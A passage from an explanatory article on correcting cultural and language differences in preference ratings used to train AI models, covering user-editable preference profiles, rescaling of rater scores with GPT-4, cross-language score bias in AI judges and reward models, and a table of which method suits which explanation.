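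Corrections helped most when the system had seen only a few choices. In all four cases, participants preferred the profile that included their corrections to the one based on choices alone, even for movies with the confirm-or-remove option, where corrections did not improve predictions. A profile that people prefer is therefore not necessarily more accurate, although their corrections may have described tastes that 20 choices between movies couldn't reveal.

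The experiments did not compare countries. Letting users edit inferred preferences could help across cultures because a user can remove "prefers courteous answers" if they chose those answers only out of politeness. But confirming an inference is also a signal, so its meaning may differ between groups too. People who tend to agree with statements may confirm wrong inferences, and people who see the system as an expert may hesitate to correct it. Developers could measure this by including a few inferences they know to be wrong and checking how often each group removes them.

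### Language bias in automated judges

Some methods use an AI model for part of the correction. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023), GPT-4 took each rater's score and written explanation and produced a new score from 0 to 100 using a rubric. The new scores agreed well with those of experts. The correlation between raters stayed about the same, which suggests that the method did not simply erase their disagreements. But the method can make ratings comparable across languages only if the model applies the rubric equally strictly in each one.

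*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges score the same answers differently in different languages. The study gave four prompted AI judges and four reward models the same questions and answers in 23 languages, using professional translations. The prompted judges' average scores differed by about half a point between languages on a scale from 1 to 5, which is more than the largest gap between regions in the D3CODE ratings of offensiveness (0.39 points). A developer who used such a judge to correct for cultural differences could add a bigger error than the one they were trying to remove.

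Languages with less training data, such as Hindi and Hebrew, tended to get higher scores than English, French and Italian. Judges gave higher scores when they were less certain about a text, but this did not fully explain the differences between languages. Two newer models showed the same pattern. Meta's researchers found a reward model that favored English answers to Hindi prompts, so developers can't assume that the bias always favors languages with less training data.

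The usual test of a judge doesn't show whether its scores are comparable across languages, because it only checks whether the judge picks the better of two answers in the same language. One reward model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But when Zhou and colleagues applied the same cut-off score to both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

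A separate cut-off for each language would help, but the system would have to identify the language correctly. When the researchers put Hindi content inside English text, a standard tool labeled 44% of the prompts as English. The more lenient English cut-off then applied to them, and the share that passed rose from 50% to 75%.

### Which method suits which explanation

| Explanation of a group difference | Suitable methods | Main risk |
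|---|---|---|
| The groups report the same preference differently. | Vignettes, or a severity model with shared texts. Comparisons or centring are enough if only the order of the answers matters. | The correction removes a real difference in satisfaction. |
| The groups understand the question differently. | A more concrete question, interviews, and vignettes to check whether people order the same cases differently. | The new wording also means different things in different languages. |
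| The groups want different things. | Reward models for groups or individuals, with inferences that users can edit. | The model learns a reporting habit as a preference. |

An anchor such as "See less often" can help with the first explanation if the developer has checked what it means in each country. Group reward models should come last, because they learn any remaining habits or misunderstandings along with people's preferences.

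To find out why the blunt answer scored 4 in country A and 2 in country B, a developer could start by asking both groups to rate the same few described cases. If B's raters also scored these about two points lower, the gap would probably come from how they use the scale. If both groups scored the cases alike, the developer would still have to ask B's raters which answer they would rather receive before choosing between a separate model and a clearer question.
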